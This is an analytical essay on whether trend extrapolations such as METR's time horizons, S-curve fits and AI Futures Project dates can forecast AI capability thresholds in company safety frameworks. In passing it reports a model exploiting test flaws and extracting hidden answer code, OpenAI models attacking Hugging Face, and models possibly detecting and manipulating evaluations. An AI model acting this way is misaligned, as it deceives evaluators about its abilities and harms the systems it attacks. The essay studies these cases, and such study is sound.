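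The estimates quickly lose precision, as the one for Opus 4.6 shows. Its 95% range runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, any date calculated from it has a range of about 15 months. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any earlier public model. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

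The slope of METR's time horizon trend has been more robust than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast date by about five months.

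Each doubling of task length may not represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and their plot of a direct estimate of each system's ability almost matched METR's chart. But they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should keep to the pattern.

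*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set. AI systems did worse on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

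### The flattening that didn't come

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the Wharton business school fitted an S-curve that we can check against these measurements. They used 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found the inflection point, where this type of curve reaches half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later, so if the curve passes close to its 2.3 hours, the ceiling can't be much above 4.6 hours.

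METR measured Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December, after the study's data ended but before the study appeared. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the study's date. Even the low end of that model's very wide range is above the ceiling.

The S-curve had fitted the existing data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. This was weak evidence, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in time, whereas METR fits the logarithm of time. When errors are measured in time, a 20% error on a two-hour time horizon counts for much more than one on a two-minute horizon, so the few newest models dominate the comparison. METR also argues against fitting such curves because, with data only from the early part, tiny changes in the measurements produce very different ceilings.

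Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that splits ability into two parts that multiply: the underlying language model and the reasoning training that teaches it to work through a problem step by step. Each part follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Their product looks exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. This is an envelope curve like Stine's for vehicles, and it keeps rising only if someone finds a third component. METR's November results show no flattening so far. We can't tell from the time horizons alone whether that is because of a new component or because reasoning had more room to improve.

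### From 1% to 70% in eight months

Some benchmark scores rise too fast to extrapolate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

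A forecaster in March had no slope to extrapolate. Applying METR's four-month doubling time would have predicted a rise from 1% to 4% by November. Percentage scores are poor quantities to extrapolate from near zero, because many of the tasks may be about equally difficult. If so, scores stay close to zero until ability reaches that difficulty, then rise quickly. The success rate at a single task length on METR's curve follows the same pattern.

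The date of the crossing also depends on which setup is used. AI solved ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with the adapted setup but still hasn't solved it with the standard one.

### Dates for automated AI research

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do AI research matter more than forecasts of any test score, because such AI could speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which this happens in 2027. The group moved its dates later during 2025 and then earlier again. Most of the dates below are for the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers.

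| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 (all the authors) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) explains the April change. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower threshold makes the forecast date about six months earlier, so part of the April change rests on his impression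 of one model.

The November forecast gives an earlier date than the Automated Coder forecast, even though its milestone is harder. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Before November, even the author who expected this milestone soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

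Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published later that month. The 13-year gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because full automation involves far more than replacing AI researchers, and someone could consistently believe both dates. The two sides are easier to compare on AI that outperforms human experts in general. AI Futures gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. These estimates still differ greatly, and 2027 will provide some evidence about which is closer.

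### The measure and the event

Where trend forecasts of AI milestones can be scored at all, they have predicted the quantity they track much better than the event it is supposed to signal.

| Forecast | Measured quantity | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-scale hardware came early | Human-level AI did not come with it |
| Cotra, 2020 | Algorithms improved much faster than assumed | Transformative AI by about 2050: not yet due |
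| METR, 2025 | Time horizon well ahead of the trend | Automation of many month-long software tasks by 2030: not yet due |
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues, 2026 | Passed the ceiling at once | None forecast |

In all four cases the quantity rose faster than forecast, whereas clock speeds and aircraft progressed more slowly than forecast. But the first row is a reason not to read too much into this.

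Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the time horizon may have a similar problem. In November, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. He estimated from benchmark scores that the best models in September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for real work. When he compared the same models, the benchmark figure was still 33 times higher than the real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google.

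A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improved as fast as it does on benchmarks, it would be only about a year and a half behind. Naam finds that it has improved much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October, which would make the delay longer and harder to estimate. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and his 26.7 hours is converted from an index of many benchmarks rather than measured by METR. He also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length are impossible, no AI can reach 80% on them.

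Anthropic may be much closer to the event that the AI Futures Project is trying to date. METR reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. But Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate or compare it with OpenAI's figures.

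## Which features of these cases do AI capability thresholds share?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a list of AI capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they expect a new danger or a large change in the pace of events. They promise stronger security and tighter controls for any system that reaches one. Unlike the chip roadmap, the lists contain no dates.

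### Three companies' definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. Either AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress is running at double its normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double that rate would bring an 81-fold gain, as much as two normal years, and the doubling time would fall from 3.8 months to 1.9.

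OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two capability levels, High and the more severe Critical. For AI self-improvement, a system is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines two levels for AI research but gives no numerical rate of progress for either. AI reaches one when its use results in progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the other when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

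Anthropic and OpenAI therefore do name a number, but in both cases it is a pace. A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that the pace won't change, so the line can never reach a threshold defined as a faster pace. The forecaster has to predict the change in pace, as the AI Futures Project tries to do with coding uplift.

The thresholds for other dangers don't include a number on any measured trend. Anthropic's lower level for chemical and biological weapons is still AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, and its higher level is AI that can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical cyber ability as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or planning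 and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. Google's levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all depend on "additional expected harm at severe scale".

### Seven features compared

| Feature | A case that had it | A case that lacked it | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 1.5 °C limit | Powered flight | Partly: written down, but often rewritten |
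| Measured quantity is the one that defines the threshold | Half-pitch of chips | Quantum code-breaking | Rarely |
| Tested theory from cause to outcome | Carbon budget | Stine's speed curve | As far as training loss, not as far as danger |
| Steady inputs | CO2 emissions | Factoring after 2009 | Steady growth so far, with limits in sight |
| Repeated earlier crossings | Chip generations | Atlantic circulation | A few, each of a different kind |
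| Reliable precursor | Fermi's pile | Atlantic circulation | None tested |
| Crossing recognisable at the time | RSA-768 | 1.5 °C limit | Within weeks at best |

**A fixed threshold.** The 1.5 °C limit has not changed since 2015, whereas Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. Some revisions were large. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but the current one requires replacing the entire research staff. Other revisions were clarifications. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that readers found the doubling test ambiguous, so five weeks after introducing it the company specified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. OpenAI is also rewriting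 its framework, according to Constantin's August article *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The meaning of 1.5 °C also shifted, but by 0.07 °C, which converts to three and a half years of warming. The same conversion isn't possible for AI, because nobody knows how many doublings lie between automating one junior researcher and automating all of them.

Some AI thresholds also depend on what the assessors know. Google's level for stealth applies once the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. A model could reach that level because the tests are poor, and drop below it when someone designs better tests.

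Chip roadmaps use a quantity, the half-pitch, that an engineer can measure on a finished chip. AI capability thresholds refer to extra harm at severe scale, which no test of a model measures directly because it depends on how many people want to attack, how skilled they are and how well their targets defend themselves. The nearest series come from bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models now complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and performance in some areas doubles every eight months. This is a real trend in a dangerous ability, but none of the three companies has put its threshold on that scale, and it is unclear how far apprentice-level tasks are from breaking into hardened systems. Forecasters of quantum code-breaking have the same difficulty with qubits.

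Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research. These would be easier to date, but the date would apply to the substitute threshold rather than the original one.

**A tested theory.** AI does have one well-tested link between cause and outcome. Scaling laws relate the computing power used in training, $C$, to the training loss, $L$, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

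$$L = L_\infty + \frac{a}{C^{\,b}}.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to experiments. A widely used fit from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) implies that $b$ is about 0.15, so ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the loss above $L_\infty$.

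The link from training inputs to loss resembles the link from cumulative emissions to temperature, since people can measure the input and predict the outcome. But the climate threshold is itself a temperature, while no company defines its threshold as a level of training loss. AI forecasters therefore need a second link, from loss to ability, which is much weaker. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that once a task begins to show real progress with scaling, performance tends to keep improving predictably. Before that point, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. In 2025, Epoch's example of a task with little sign of improvement was proving a substantial new theorem without help, and AI systems have since proved many.

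**Steady inputs.** The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Companies are planning and building the data centres that the next few years of growth would need. Epoch argues that the growth can continue to 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times the computing power of those in 2025. This steady growth is the strongest reason to think AI resembles the successful cases, and few of the historical forecasters knew as much about their inputs as AI forecasters do.

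But steady growth is harder to sustain than steady emissions. Epoch estimates that the largest training runs each used about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips, and that the total capacity of those chips grows only 2.3-fold a year. If training compute and chip capacity both kept growing at their current rates, a single run would need every such chip in five to seven years, between 2030 and 2032. Longer runs would postpone this a little. Growth could also end sooner if investors lost confidence, governments imposed tight rules, or chips or electricity ran short. Factoring records slowed after 2009, when the effort behind them stopped growing, although the mathematics had not changed.

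**Earlier crossings.** When chipmakers wrote the first roadmap, they had already been through several generations, each the same step as the last. AI companies have also crossed a few thresholds. OpenAI prepared for the High level in biology in June 2025, put GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cyber ability, and later put its next model, Astra, at Critical. These thresholds differ in level or field, so the interval between two of them is little help in predicting how long the next will take. The frameworks also gave no dates, so nobody can score their accuracy on timing, even for the thresholds that AI has crossed. The time horizon is more like the chip industry's shrink factor, because every doubling repeats the same measurement.

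Some AI developers have set or planned precursors to their capability thresholds. Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up, but in October 2024 the company reported that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. Faster progress would also shorten the time a buffer lasts. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and at double that pace it lasts five.

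Fermi's group knew from theory that its inverse neutron count would reach zero at the critical size, but nobody knows what score on any test would mean that AI can automate research. Anthropic also warns that its systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, a problem the reactor builders didn't have.

**Recognising the crossing.** In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside experts disputed whether OpenAI had already passed its Critical cyber threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought that the incident either crossed the threshold or showed that OpenAI needed to explain where it was. The article also reports a possible defence, that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that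 gives deep control of a computer's operating system. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in another model, Astra, which had played no part in the attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the threshold.

That took 25 days, far less than the ten years it may take to confirm 1.5 °C. A change of pace will probably be harder to confirm. The earlier example used a quantity that normally doubles every two years, with yearly shocks of 0.2 in its natural logarithm. If its pace suddenly doubled, the extra progress would take about 16 months to exceed twice the typical random error. AI progress is faster, but nobody has a good estimate of its yearly shocks. Anthropic's definition avoids some of the delay by also counting a doubling that the company expects, but this makes part of the answer a forecast.

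Deciding whether AI can replace researchers takes even more judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling out that a model had done so was getting harder and more subjective. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cyber ability but none for self-improvement.

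### When better algorithms lower the requirement

Better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given ability needs, as they did for code-breaking. In Anthropic's example, a threshold that requires 81 times today's effective computing power is two years away. A forecaster who counted only the threefold annual growth in computing power would expect it in four years.

Forecasters can avoid this error by tracking results, such as the time horizon. A legal threshold based on computing power is more exposed to it. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training computation follows a measured trend, so it is easy to date when models will cross this threshold. But if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, $10^{25}$ operations in 2026 achieve what would have taken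 $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ in 2023, so the same threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In most of the historical cases, getting closer to the threshold did little to change the speed of approach. Warming releases some extra carbon, but the carbon budget allows only a small amount for it. AI that does AI research could change the speed of approach far more.

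Suppose the threshold is $D$ doublings away and each takes $T$ years at the normal pace. Suppose also that the pace rises evenly with each doubling, from normal today to $m$ times normal at the threshold. Then

$$\text{years to crossing} = T D \cdot \frac{\ln m}{m-1}.$$

If a threshold is eight doublings away and each doubling takes six months, a straight-line projection reaches it in four years. If the pace has doubled by the time AI reaches the threshold, the wait is 2.8 years, and if the pace has risen fivefold, the wait is 1.6 years. In the fivefold case, the first four doublings take 13 months and the last four take six.

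The size of $m$ is hard to estimate. Each doubling of chip components took more research effort than the last, and the same could happen in AI. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress. If the rate grew with the square root of research effort, for example, progressing five times as fast would take 25 times the effort. Experiments also need computing power, which AI researchers can't produce just by working faster. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) nevertheless argues it is quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all of AI research, because the known bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this.

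Even if we knew when research would be automated, that alone would not let us date the technologies that might follow. Epoch points out that their timing depends on how hard each one is to develop, which almost nobody has studied. Careful engineering can show that something is possible long before anyone can say when it will exist. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there.

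### The dispute over dating an AI threshold

Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project all treat trends as a usable basis for forecasts, though they forecast different things. Epoch assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. The best historical support for this rule comes from the half-pitch of chips and from Brent's line, which gave the right month for RSA-768. One objection is that in both cases the threshold was a point on the scale that forecasters were measuring. Epoch largely accepts this. It uses scaling to predict the inputs to AI and a minimum set of abilities for 2030, but says that scaling cannot predict when AI will match skilled people at every mental task. The AI Futures Project does publish dates for events of that kind, so the objection applies more strongly to its forecasts.

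In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that a sharp change may occur even when the curve looks smooth, and cite the nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to foresee it. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and in 1939 Fermi thought a self-sustaining reaction in uranium unlikely, three years before he produced one.

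Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument about timing. A trend forecaster can point out that by the autumn of 1942 Fermi's group was predicting the critical layer almost exactly, but Fermi had a tested equation and could stop adding uranium while he checked. AI developers have no such equation, and competition discourages them from stopping. The Fermi example doesn't show that AI has a critical point of this kind, however, and Yudkowsky and Soares say only that it "probably" does.

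The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AI has any such threshold to put a date on. Their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, because people need years to build products around a new method and longer to reorganise their work. They often cite factory owners, who took decades to redesign their buildings around electric motors. Similarly, the trend in aircraft speed gave roughly the right date for the first supersonic airliner, but hardly any airlines bought it.

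Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that Concorde needed airlines and passengers, whereas an AI company can use its own system for research without waiting for customers. This is a serious reply, and it is why the research thresholds matter so much. But adoption inside a company takes time too. Naam found that at OpenAI, AI performance on the staff's real work lags far behind performance on benchmarks. The argument from slow adoption is weaker for weapons, because a few determined users can be dangerous even if the rest of the economy hasn't adopted the technology.

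Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects enormous change but no sudden jump. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will already be changing the world before AI that is excellent at it arrives. Chess would be a natural example of gradual progress, because programs took decades to improve from amateur strength to Kasparov's. Yudkowsky's usual counterexample is evolution, because human brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but only humans went to the Moon.

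In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded different forecasts of whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, sooner than either had expected. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence about how suddenly AI will change the world.

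Even Christiano's "slow" scenario has the world economy doubling in four years, which means growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% normally. If he is right, a period of such growth would be an easily visible precursor. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could become dangerous inside a company before any effect appears in national accounts, so the pace of research at that company would be a better signal.

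Measurements of that pace conflict so far. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. A month later, METR reported that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which would put that company at or near its own threshold. The two companies may differ that much, or the two reports may be measuring different things.
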